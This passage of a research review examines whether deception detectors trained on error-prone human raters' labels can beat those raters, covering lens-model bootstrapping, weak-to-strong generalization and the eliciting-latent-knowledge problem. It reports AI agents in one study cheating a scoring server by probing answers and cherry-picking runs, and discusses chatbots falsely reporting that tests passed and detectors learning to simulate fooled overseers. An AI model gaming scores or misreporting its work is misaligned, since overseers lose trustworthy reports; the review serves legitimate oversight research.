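Assuming that C is zero makes this estimate slightly too optimistic. In other fields, C averages between about .02 and .06. Hartwig and Bond note that values in this range would lower G to between .73 and .86. The model's accuracy would then fall to between .26 and .31, still well above the raters'.

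A more serious problem is that the .21 may not be in the same unit as the other numbers. The .36 and .63 are correlations across speakers or statements. To get the .21, Bond and DePaulo took the gap between how judges rated truths and how they rated lies, divided it by a standard deviation that mostly reflected how much judges differed from one another, and converted the result into a correlation. In the yes-or-no studies, each judge's score is a percentage over several messages. These percentages vary much less than single verdicts, so the same gap converts to a larger correlation. If each judge had heard more messages, the .21 would have been higher even if no one had been better at detecting lies.

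For single verdicts, the correlation follows from the familiar percentages. Raters who call 47% of lies and 39% of truths "lies" have an accuracy of only about .08 when half the statements are lies. Dividing by .63 gives a model accuracy of .13. G would then fall to about .36. That would undermine Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that people use the right cues, although their direct comparisons of cues would still support it.

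But .08 is probably too low, because the .63 seems to describe mostly verdicts averaged over several judges, and averages are more accurate than single verdicts. The average of n raters has an accuracy of

r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)a))

where r is the accuracy of one rater and a is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same statements. Raters in a speech study by Chen, Levitan and colleagues, in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, had an agreement score of .135, which can stand in for a. With 40 raters, about the number in a typical experiment, the formula turns .08 into .20. That is almost the same as the original .21, though it depends on borrowing the level of agreement from a single study.

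The table converts each result into the percentage of correct verdicts on an even mix of lies and truths, assuming that the scores for lies and the scores for truths follow bell curves of equal width.

| Accuracy assumed for the raters | Accuracy of the model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| .21, with C at zero | .33 | 64% |
| .21, with C between .02 and .06 | .26 to .31 | 61% to 63% |
| .08, for single verdicts | .13 | 55% |
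| .20, for the average of 40 raters | .32 | 63% |
| Limit for a linear formula with these cues | .36 | 65% |

The higher figures also depend on the model being simple. Averaging 40 raters should remove most of their random error, so if the averages still have an Rs of only .63, much of the unexplained variation probably comes from shared reactions to things nobody measured. A formula with a handful of cues can't copy those reactions, which is an advantage if they have nothing to do with lying.

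A neural network that reads the whole answer may learn the shared reactions too. With agreement at .135, a detector that perfectly predicted the average verdict of an unlimited crowd would have an accuracy of about .22, or 59% correct verdicts. That is better than a single rater, at 54%, but worse than the simple model in the last calculation. A developer who wants to benefit from bootstrapping might therefore do better with a few well-chosen cues than with the most flexible detector.

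### The record in other fields, and one test on lies

Later research generally supports Goldberg's result, but the gains are modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting the weather. On average, the model's correlation with the outcome was .07 higher than the person's. By Kaufmann and Wittmann's count, the model did better in 42 tasks, although they list the gain as .00 in six of the 52.

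Two large gains, .73 and .67, came from one small study in which students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale. Leaving them out lowers the average gain only from .07 to about .06. The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, which might be good news for a developer who hires ordinary raters. However, when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a smaller set of studies for measurement error, experts gained slightly more than novices, and the overall gain rose to .23. That figure estimates the gain with error-free measurements, so the uncorrected .07 is a better guide to what a developer could expect in practice.

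Only one of the 52 tasks involved detecting lies, and on that task the model's correlation was .06 lower than the judges'. The data came from Szucko and Kleinmuntz's *Statistical Versus Clinical Lie Detection* (1981). They sent 15 students to steal something from an office desk, and each took a five-dollar bill. Another 15 students went for a walk. A commercial lie-detection firm then tested all 30 with a polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure and the skin's electrical response. Six experienced interpreters rated the charts for truthfulness on an eight-point scale, knowing that half the students had stolen something but not which ones.

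The interpreters' average accuracy was .23, and the more experienced ones did no better. A linear formula fitted to data on who had actually stolen reached .52, ahead of every interpreter. Szucko and Kleinmuntz concluded that a formula should replace human interpretation. Their formula learned from true labels, though, so its accuracy is not evidence for bootstrapping.

Multiplying each interpreter's G by .52 gives the accuracy of a model of that interpreter. The average is about .17, in line with the loss that Kaufmann and Wittmann report. Five of the six interpreters did better than their models. Most of them seem to have noticed something in the charts that a weighted sum of the ten measurements missed, since C was around .3 for several. The sixth interpreter had eight years of experience but an accuracy of only .08. This interpreter gave the measurements nearly the right weights (G was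 .76) but applied them inconsistently. A model of this interpreter would have reached about .40.

The experiment, with 30 students and six interpreters, is too small to show that bootstrapping generally fails for lies, but it does show that C can be large enough to matter. The .52 is probably too high, because Szucko and Kleinmuntz fitted the formula to the same charts they scored it on. In *On statistical detection of deception*, Ben-Shakhar and Lieblich doubted that even sophisticated statistical analysis of such charts would predict deception effectively.

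### Trusted speech and truthful speech

Chen and colleagues used the same voices to study which speakers people trusted and which were lying. In recorded interviews, speakers answered 24 questions about their lives and lied on a random half. In an online game, 431 raters judged 5,340 of the answers, with three raters for each. The raters were right 49.93% of the time, and only 50.75% of the time when all three agreed.

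Yet 20 of the 31 features associated with distrust were also associated with lying. Liars used more "um"s and more hedges such as "sort of", and raters distrusted both. The raters did worse with tone of voice, where only 3 of the 11 features that affected trust were related to honesty in the same direction. They trusted fast speech, although speed was unrelated to honesty. They also trusted voices that reached a high pitch, which was a sign of lying.

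The researchers then trained one classifier to predict trust and another to predict lying, using similar features. They scored both on F1, which penalises missed cases and false alarms. The trust classifier scored 66.1, against 45.0 for random guessing, and the lie classifier scored 55.5. People's verdicts were therefore easier to predict than lies, as in Hartwig and Bond's data. The comparison is a little unfair to the lie classifier, because the researchers hadn't tuned it and had reached 69.8 in earlier work with more data.

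Tone of voice predicted raters' trust better than any other group of features, but raters' instincts about it were their least reliable. Adding facts about the speaker, such as gender and native language, also improved the trust classifier. Raters had trusted 74% of answers from native English speakers and 67% of those from native Mandarin speakers, even though the experimenters had told every speaker to lie on half of the questions. A model trained on these judgments would apply that bias more consistently than the raters did.

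Chen and colleagues scored the trust classifier only on predicting trust, so its accuracy at detecting lies is unknown. Under the lens model, raters with an accuracy of about zero should produce a model that is no more accurate, unless something the model doesn't capture was cancelling out the raters' real skill.

### How strong are the cues really?

The limit of .36 rests on published research about how liars behave, and the effects reported in that research may be inflated. In Hartwig and Bond's table, the cue most strongly related to lying is seeming indifferent, with a correlation of .45, but this comes from only 100 speakers. Correlations are much weaker for cues that researchers have studied more. Answer length has a correlation of −.04 with lying, based on 1,812 speakers, and eye contact has a correlation of .00, based on 1,491. Small studies would produce this pattern if they were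 more likely to be published when they found something striking. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Timothy Luke (2019) used simulations to argue that publication bias and small samples may have greatly inflated many of these effects.

Hartwig and Bond left out formulas whose cues had been picked because they worked in the same data, and they used correlations adjusted for the number of cues. But these precautions can't make up for unpublished studies.

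The same cue can also suggest lying in one setting and honesty in another. In earlier research, liars gave fewer details, and people took a lack of detail as a sign of lying. In Chen and colleagues' interviews, lies were longer and more specific than truths, and raters distrusted longer and more specific answers. A model of the rater fitted in one setting could weigh detail in the wrong direction in the other.

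If the cues are weaker than published, the limit, Re, falls. The model's estimated accuracy doesn't change directly, because it is the raters' accuracy divided by their consistency. With an accuracy of .21 and a consistency of .63, that estimate is .33, and Re can't be lower than this unless raters know something that the cues don't capture. If the true Re is much lower, then the .21 is probably too high, and so is the .33.

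These limits apply to people telling lies in laboratories, often with little at stake and no risk of anyone checking their story. Raters of AI outputs sometimes have much better evidence. If a chatbot reports that software passed its tests, a rater who can see the test log has a far stronger cue than hesitation or lack of detail. Re would then be higher, and a model of the rater could be much more accurate, provided it also had access to the log.

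## The case that weak labels can draw out what a strong model knows

A formula fitted to raters' verdicts can draw only on the cues and the verdicts. A detector built on a large language model can also draw on what the model learned in pretraining, from an enormous amount of text that presumably included fraud trials, corrected news stories and people explaining how someone had tricked them. If the model can already tell deceptive answers from honest ones, the raters' verdicts only have to indicate which of the many distinctions it can draw the developer wants.

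Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this argument about people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only needs to elicit what the model already knows. A model "knows" a distinction in this sense if its internal activity differs between the two kinds of case, whether or not its answers reflect the difference. The paper also describes the opposite possibility, that the strong model learns to imitate its supervisor, mistakes included, because that is what the training rewards.

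Elicitation could work even with very poor labels. Suppose a model already has two concepts that might fit the labels, "deceptive" and "sounds evasive", and that they disagree about a fifth of all answers. Only the disputed answers help to choose between them. If raters are right 54% of the time on these answers and err at random, about 660 disputed answers give a 98% chance that most of their labels match the right concept. Getting that many takes about 3,300 labels in total, which is affordable. But if most raters mistake evasive honesty for deception, most labels on the disputed answers will match the wrong concept, however many are collected.

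Burns and colleagues list some assumptions behind their hopes for the method, two of which seem especially important for a deception detector. One is that the concept the developer cares about, such as honesty, comes naturally to the model. The other is that a model fresh from pretraining has no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive its trainers.

### The experiment

To test the idea without waiting for superhuman AI, Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

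1. Train a small model on true labels for half of the data, then have it label the other half. This is the supervisor, and its labels contain mistakes.
2. Finetune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. (Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a specific task.)
3. Finetune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out how well it could have done.

When the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

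PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy)

The invented figures at the start of this report were 54% for a typical rater and 85% for a detector trained on true labels, a gap of 31 percentage points. A detector that reaches 70% closes 16 of those points, so its PGR is 52%. A detector that just copies its raters has a PGR of zero.

### What GPT-4 learned from much weaker models

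Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues tried, but by very different margins.

| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | PGR with the most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, smallest supervisor and largest student | About 25% | Nearly 80%, with a confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% with supervisors closer to the student in size | Higher, especially for large students, with a chain of intermediate models |
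| Reward modelling | About 10%, rarely above 20% | About 10 to 20 points higher, with extra training on conversations |

The language tasks were yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, the sentiment of a text and similar matters, with roughly equal numbers of each answer. Here the most effective addition was a confidence term, which rewards the student for standing by its own verdicts. In place of the supervisor's label, the student trains toward a mixture:

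target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

The weight α rises gradually during early training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 60% chance of being deceptive, while the student's own verdict is "honest", which counts as zero. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the student trains toward "honest" despite the supervisor's label.

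The student needs a cut-off to turn its predictions into verdicts. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch fell on each side, which suited their balanced data. For less balanced data, they suggest estimating the shares from the supervisor's predictions. With raters who mistake many truths for lies, the estimated share of deceptive answers could be far too high. If 10% of answers were deceptive, raters with the error rates in Bond and DePaulo's review would mark about 40% as deceptive, and a student using that share would label about four times as many answers deceptive as it should.

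In chess, the student had to name the best move in a puzzle. Larger students recovered less of the gap from a given supervisor, whereas in the language tasks they recovered more. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning, so finetuning on the bad labels had hidden an ability the model already had. Bootstrapping reduced the problem. The smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one, and so on up to the full-sized student.

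Reward modelling is probably the closest of the three to rating a chatbot for deception. The model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues suggest that PGR was low because this comparison doesn't correspond to anything prominent in a pretrained model. Training the student further on the conversations, without the human ratings, helped somewhat. The "true" labels in this task were people's preferences, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the student agreed with people.

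These experiments date from 2023, and the strongest student model they used is now several generations old. The basic effect also appears with other models. The research group EleutherAI found consistent gains on 21 language datasets when Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, which has about sixteen times as many parameters. Most of the modifications the group tried didn't help, and only a version of the confidence term showed signs of a consistent benefit.

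### Why pretraining makes a difference

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) model the student's head start mathematically. They treat each case as a point in a space with many dimensions. The true label depends on how far the point lies along one direction, which the student has to find. A random starting direction is nearly at right angles to the correct one, typically about 89 degrees away in 4,000 dimensions. On the difficult kind of task they study, a student that starts there makes almost no progress, even with true labels.

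The analysis treats pretraining as finding the direction along which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is related to the task, the student starts much closer to the correct direction. Within a certain region around the correct direction, the average pull toward it is stronger than the distortion from the supervisor's mistakes. The proof guarantees this only within a few degrees, although in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

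For a student that starts inside the region, Yao and colleagues prove a limit on its expected error, measured as the squared distance from the correct direction:

squared distance ≤ s × starting value + (1 − s) × floor

The share s is 1 at the start and shrinks as training goes on, so the limit moves from the starting value down to the floor. The floor is

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ sets the size of each training step, G reflects how much individual examples vary, μ is the strength of the pull toward the correct direction, and φ is the supervisor's bias. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but the second depends on the supervisor. Halving the bias halves the distance that this term allows, while adding more labels with the same bias leaves it unchanged. For raters, the closest thing to φ is probably shared error, since it measures a distortion that remains after averaging over all cases.

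The theorem only limits how large the student's error can be. It doesn't prove that the student beats its supervisor or that progress must stop exactly at the floor. The evidence for both comes from experiments. In simulations, students with a good start quickly overtook the supervisor and then leveled off. With much longer training, they slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's level.

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real language models. They took copies saved at successive points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained a simple classifier on each copy's internal activations, using labels from a model about one-seventh the size. The classifiers judged which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. For roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia, the classifier was no more accurate than the smaller model that supplied its labels. Later copies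 did better, until accuracy leveled off and fluctuated.

They also tested how well a linear probe could detect the relevant distinction in each copy. On the harmlessness task, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well Pythia learned from weak labels. A developer could run the same test before paying for raters, though it requires some true labels. If a probe trained on known cases can't separate deceptive from honest answers, training on raters' judgments is unlikely to draw out the distinction either.

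### Choosing which labels to trust

Even a biased supervisor is right about some cases, so a developer might do better by training only on its more reliable labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small neural network to find these labels. The network uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer is correct. Its training requires questions with known answers, but those questions can come from a different dataset. The network then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

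The table gives the percentage of questions that students answered correctly. The last three columns use equal numbers of training examples.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Contest mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
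| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On the knowledge questions, filtering increased the gain from weak labels from about one percentage point to seven, nearly as much as true labels gave. The mathematics student gained much less from filtering because unfiltered labels already worked well. In chess, the student did better with filtered labels than with true ones. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles, which were easier than average. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, accuracy was still 43.6%. Accuracy reached 48.2% with a chain of progressively larger students, each supervising the next.

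Filtering didn't always close the gap, though. OLMo2-13B reached 41.5% on the chess puzzles with trusted labels, compared with 54.5% with true ones. The trust functions also worked poorly when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

A trust function for human raters would need other evidence, such as how long a rater spent on an answer or whether they opened the test log, because a developer can't read their activations. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

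The "before training" column also shows a problem with PGR. OLMo2-13B answered 73.8% of the knowledge questions correctly before seeing any of the supervisor's labels. Measured from the supervisor's 43.1%, the untrained student would already have a PGR of 81%. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student was already good at the task before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score. By that measure, unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible gain and trusted labels recovered 96%.

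Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as finetuning, though finetuning on weak labels with an added confidence term was still generally better. A developer should therefore compare any detector trained on raters' marks with the same model simply asked whether each answer is deceptive, to see whether training on the marks improved accuracy.

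### Methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The student's main task was to predict which chatbot replies people or other judges would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

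One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, is especially relevant to raters because it estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. It starts with the supervisor's confidence and the untrained student's own prediction, obtained by prompting the student about each pair of replies in several ways. From these it estimates the supervisor's error rate on each kind of example, then combines that estimate with the student's prediction to calculate a corrected label. The method trains the student on the corrected labels, then uses the trained student to correct them again. In principle, a developer could apply this method to raters' marks.

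Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internals for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies switch places. It gives more weight to labels that agree with this direction, then adjusts the student, without labels, to give confident answers that don't depend on which reply comes first.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels, an advantage that a developer with only raters' marks would lack. Some cheated by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best, or by changing one prediction at a time to work out the correct answers. Wen and colleagues disqualified the cheating they detected, but they acknowledge that repeated scoring had essentially turned their test data into data for choosing methods.

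Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The researchers could still adjust settings for each new task, but not the methods themselves.

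In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was only half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues had used the label-correcting method, but the model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, by requiring an immediate choice between A and B. Similarly, the second-best method had failed on coding because it relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. Both failures fit the elicitation argument, because weak labels can't draw out an ability that the student lacks or the method can't access.

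### Supervisors that barely beat guessing

None of these language-model experiments includes a result for a supervisor that is right about 54% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The supervisors in the trust-function experiments scored only 4.3% in mathematics and 6.9% in chess, but guessing would almost never produce a correct answer to those questions. They may therefore give far more information than a rater who scores 54% where guessing scores 50%.

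The lowest accuracy that Burns and colleagues state for a supervisor on a yes-or-no task is 57.6%, though some of their smallest models may have done worse on the harder language tasks, for which they don't list figures. The 57.6% comes from a side experiment with science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe that could read only ten of a model's internal features, and the student was a probe that could read all of them, so it could copy the supervisor's mistakes exactly. Trained on 13,000 of the supervisor's labels, the student did little better than the supervisor. But when the researchers trained students on true labels, with enough reversed at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

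The result supports the theory of random errors but offers little reassurance about errors that a student can predict. Even if the errors are random, the formula for noisy labels implies that we would need about 3.6 times as many labels at 54% accuracy as at 57.6%.

Filtering labels by confidence may help more when the labels are poor. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. With random errors, a mark that is 60% likely to be right is worth about six ordinary ones, so keeping only the best fifth of raters' marks could be worthwhile. This requires raters to be more accurate when they are more confident, as the supervising models generally were.

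Theory suggests that even worse supervision can succeed under the right conditions. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a supervisor trained on a small number of true labels, whose accuracy falls toward 50% as the problem grows. The student trains on a much larger number of labels produced by the supervisor. Depending on the number of these labels, the student's accuracy either stays at 50% or approaches 100%. In some cases, the student does better with these labels than it would have with the supervisor's few true labels, which would have left it no better than guessing.

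This requires the correct distinction to stand out more clearly in the student's features than in the supervisor's. The proof also assumes linear classifiers and normally distributed data, so it shows what is possible, not what a language model trained on raters' labels would do.

More labels can also do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model, with no difference in ability or pretraining. The student can still outperform the supervisor, but in many cases only with an intermediate number of labels, because it learns too little from too few and reproduces the supervisor's errors when given too many. The paper cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage.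 If a student can learn the raters' errors, it may be better to stop collecting labels early, though the right stopping point is hard to find without true labels.

To get a sense of scale, suppose that a detector could recover the same share of the gap as the students in these experiments, starting from raters at 54% with a ceiling of 85%:

| Source of the PGR | PGR | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
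| GPT-4 experiments, reward modelling, plain finetuning | 10% | 57% |
| GPT-4 experiments, language tasks, plain finetuning | 25% | 62% |
| Agents' best method, coding | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-4 experiments, language tasks, confidence term | 80% | 79% |
| Agents' best method, chatbot preferences | 97% | 84% |

The second row only matches the hypothetical 62% for a vote among fifty raters, while the last two rows come close to the ceiling. All five figures may be too optimistic, because in the GPT-4 experiments PGR on language tasks and chess tended to fall as supervisors got weaker.

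### Are small models good stand-ins for raters?

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why their results might not carry over to human supervisors. The first is that large language models learn from text written by people, so they may be very good at predicting what people will say. For a student model trained on human labels, predicting the rater's answer could then be easier than judging the case. The students in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting small language models, and the larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

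They tested an extreme version of this worry by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, so that the student could imitate it by reading it. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term, though the confidence term still produced real gains on several tasks. The problem should be milder for a deception detector, because raters' verdicts won't appear in a chatbot's answers. Still, a model that can predict raters' reactions almost perfectly could imitate their verdicts about as easily as if it could read them.

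Their second concern is that the students may have seen the tasks before. Pretraining text probably contained science questions like those in the experiments, along with their answers. A superhuman model might have abilities that nobody has written about, and these could be harder to draw out.

In reply, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, supervised classifiers built on two of these models. One reached 60.7%, against 63.7% with true labels, and the other reached 64.2%, against 74.9%. The PGRs were 58% and 42%, so weak labels can draw out a distinction that a model has never seen anyone name. (With a thousand categories to choose from, AlexNet was nowhere near guessing.)

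The reply to the second concern is more convincing than the reply to the first. The gain remained large in the image experiment, which removed the suspected advantage, but nearly disappeared when imitation was made easy. Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which a strong model would be trained on people's labels for questions outside their expertise. For deception, that would mean training a detector on ordinary raters' labels for cases where the truth is known, then comparing it with the raters, their pooled vote and the same model before training.

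## The case that the detector will learn what people believe

Training on raters' labels rewards a detector for predicting what raters will say, whether or not they are right. If some feature of an answer misleads most raters, a detector that makes the same mistake will match more labels than one that judges the answer correctly. Language models may be especially good at predicting raters' judgments because they learned from human writing.

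### Two detectors that fit the same labels

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people watch the predicted video to judge whether the diamond will be safe. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the system must represent the tampering internally to predict the video correctly. The developers therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the diamond.

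The reporter trains on answers from people, and two very different reporters could reproduce those answers. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that. The labels give no reason to prefer either one when people judge correctly, because both give the same answer, but when people make a predictable mistake, the human simulator copies it and fits the labels better.

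A deception detector built on a language model is a reporter in this sense. Suppose a chatbot receives a log with two failed tests and writes a confident report that the software passed. If most raters believe the report, most will label it "honest". A direct translator would use the model's information about the failed tests and flag the report, while a human simulator would label it "honest". Training would favour the human simulator because its answer matches most of the raters' labels.

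The size of this advantage depends on how often most raters are wrong. In an invented case from the discussion of noisy labels, raters are wrong 40% of the time on four-fifths of answers and 70% of the time on the rest, for an average noise rate of 46%.

| Detector | Agreement with raters' labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 54% | 100% |
| Human simulator | 62% | 80% |

A developer who keeps the detector that best fits the labels will keep the human simulator, even with little data. With 25 labels on the misleading answers, or about 125 labels in total, there is a 98% chance that most labels on those answers will match the human simulator's verdicts. Collecting more labels makes the developer even more likely to choose the wrong detector.

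A stronger model can also make things worse. A weak model might be unable to tell which answers mislead people, so it would have to treat all answers alike. Its best policy would then be to give the true verdict on every answer, which matches 54% of the labels, while always giving the false verdict matches 46%. A model that can recognise the misleading answers can match more labels by giving the false verdict on those and the true verdict on the rest.

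Random mistakes don't contribute to this problem, because a human simulator can't predict them any better than a direct translator can. The argument also allows for a detector that is more accurate than its individual raters. In the table, the human simulator is right 80% of the time and a single rater 54%. But a human simulator can't be more accurate than the vote of a very large crowd, because it predicts that vote. By the earlier estimate, such a crowd would be right only about 59% of the time.

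The ceiling may also fall once people start to use the detector. Christiano and colleagues point out that a system that searches for plans a human simulator approves of is searching for plans that fool people. Similarly, if a developer trained a chatbot to avoid the detector's flags, the deceptions that raters miss would make up a growing share of those that remain.

### Replies that change the labels

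Most of the report considers a more favourable situation, in which people make no mistakes on the training cases. Even then, training might produce a human simulator, which would fail later on cases too hard for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues want a method that would prevent this however the predictor works internally, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one coherent situation, even an unlikely one, in which it would fail. When they call a reply insufficient, they mean that it comes with no guarantee. They still find it plausible that ordinary training would produce a direct translator, since the model already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

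Their first group of replies consists of ways to get labels that a human simulator would get wrong. For example, a person could devise the tampering, try to fool other people with it, and then label the case. If the observers checked the camera software for only three of a hundred weaknesses and missed the one used in the tampering, a reporter that simulates them would disagree with the label. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter would pass every training case and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

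AI assistants could help labellers understand more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow. With the same resources, the predictor could still know more than the best-informed labeller. A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches for the change to a person's picture of the world that would make their predictions most accurate. However, the most accurate picture might not include familiar things like diamonds, in which case the person couldn't use it to label anything about them.

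These counterexamples seem less worrying for the deceptions that raters of today's chatbots have to judge. A person who sees the test log can understand that the chatbot misreported it. Raters usually go wrong because they lack evidence or time, and a detector that simulated a careful, fully informed person would be excellent. But the labels come from ordinary raters, who read the answer quickly and are right 54% of the time.

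### Replies that change the training

The other replies keep the labels unchanged and penalise a property that a human simulator is likely to have. Christiano and colleagues propose five such penalties. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which followed a contest for new ideas, adds a reward for reporters whose answers vary more.

| What training penalises or rewards | Why it might favour a direct translator | Counterexample |
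|---|---|---|
| Penalty for complexity | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's internal picture is vast and unfamiliar, translating it could be more complex than simulating a person |
| Penalty for computation | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | With a large enough predictor, even looking things up could take longer than human-style reasoning |
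| Penalty for relying on the predictor's final steps | A simulator needs the finished video, while a translator can use earlier steps | A reporter could answer early whenever it can tell that a person will believe the diamond is safe |
| Penalty for working with many predictors | A simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor | A simulator could check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense with all others |
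| Penalty for inconsistent answers | A simulator may report tampering in one scene and miss it in a nearly identical one | A reporter could learn to look consistent on every check that people can make |
| Reward for variable answers | A simulator ignores changes in the predictor that don't affect the video | A simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and vary its answers among things a person might believe |

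Christiano and colleagues consider some of the counterexamples weaker than others. They see real hope in combining challenging training cases with a limit on computation, and they describe their case against consistency checks as "very far from watertight". Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution.

A developer could also try a consistency check on a deception detector. If a chatbot makes the same false claim in a firm tone and in a hesitant one, the detector's score should hardly change. A large change would suggest that the detector responds to tone, as raters might.

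The complexity penalty looks less promising for language models. It relies on a simulation of human reasoning being complex to build, but a model that predicts human text has already learned much of what the simulation needs. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people. They leave this case aside because they think a reporter that models people from scratch is the harder problem, and that a solution to it should cover both cases.

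### How many mistakes would be too many?

All these penalties assume error-free labels. If one of them favoured the direct translator, it could presumably outweigh a few wrong labels. According to Christiano and colleagues, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would clearly be safe if training takes 10,000 labels, but with a billion labels the rate might have to be around one in a billion. Errors are far more common in the invented case above, where most raters misjudge 2,000 of every 10,000 answers.

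Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic that developers could reduce the number of mistakes or make them matter less:

- Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative.
- An AI critic could point out ways in which a labeller might be wrong, so that the labeller passes over doubtful cases.
- Developers could find the few labels with the most influence on the reporter and recheck or discard them.

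Rechecking influential labels works only if mistakes are rare enough to stand out, and they wouldn't be if a fifth of all answers misled most raters. Letting raters skip cases they are unsure about is more promising. It would reduce shared errors if raters were unsure about the answers that fool them, but a skilful deception may not raise any doubts.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

A real detector would probably copy some of its raters' predictable mistakes, rather than all or none of them as in the cases considered so far. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out exactly which mistakes a simple kind of student would copy. The student's verdict is a weighted sum of fixed features, with the weights fitted to the supervisor's labels by least squares. A probe on a language model's internal activations can work this way.

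Their result comes from splitting the supervisor's error into two parts. One part is a pattern that some weighted sum of the student's features can reproduce. The remainder has no correlation with any of those features. Least squares copies the reproducible part in full and drops the remainder, which gives

supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error

student's error = inherited error + floor

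All the quantities are average squared errors. The floor is the error the student would have even with true labels, because its features can't express the truth perfectly. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the student improves on its supervisor only if the filtered error is larger than the floor.

Suppose raters distrust answers with many hedges and also become more suspicious late in the afternoon. A detector that reads only the text can represent hedging but not the time of day. If the two are unrelated, the detector will learn the raters' bias against hedges but not their afternoon suspicion.

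### Two worlds with equally good supervisors

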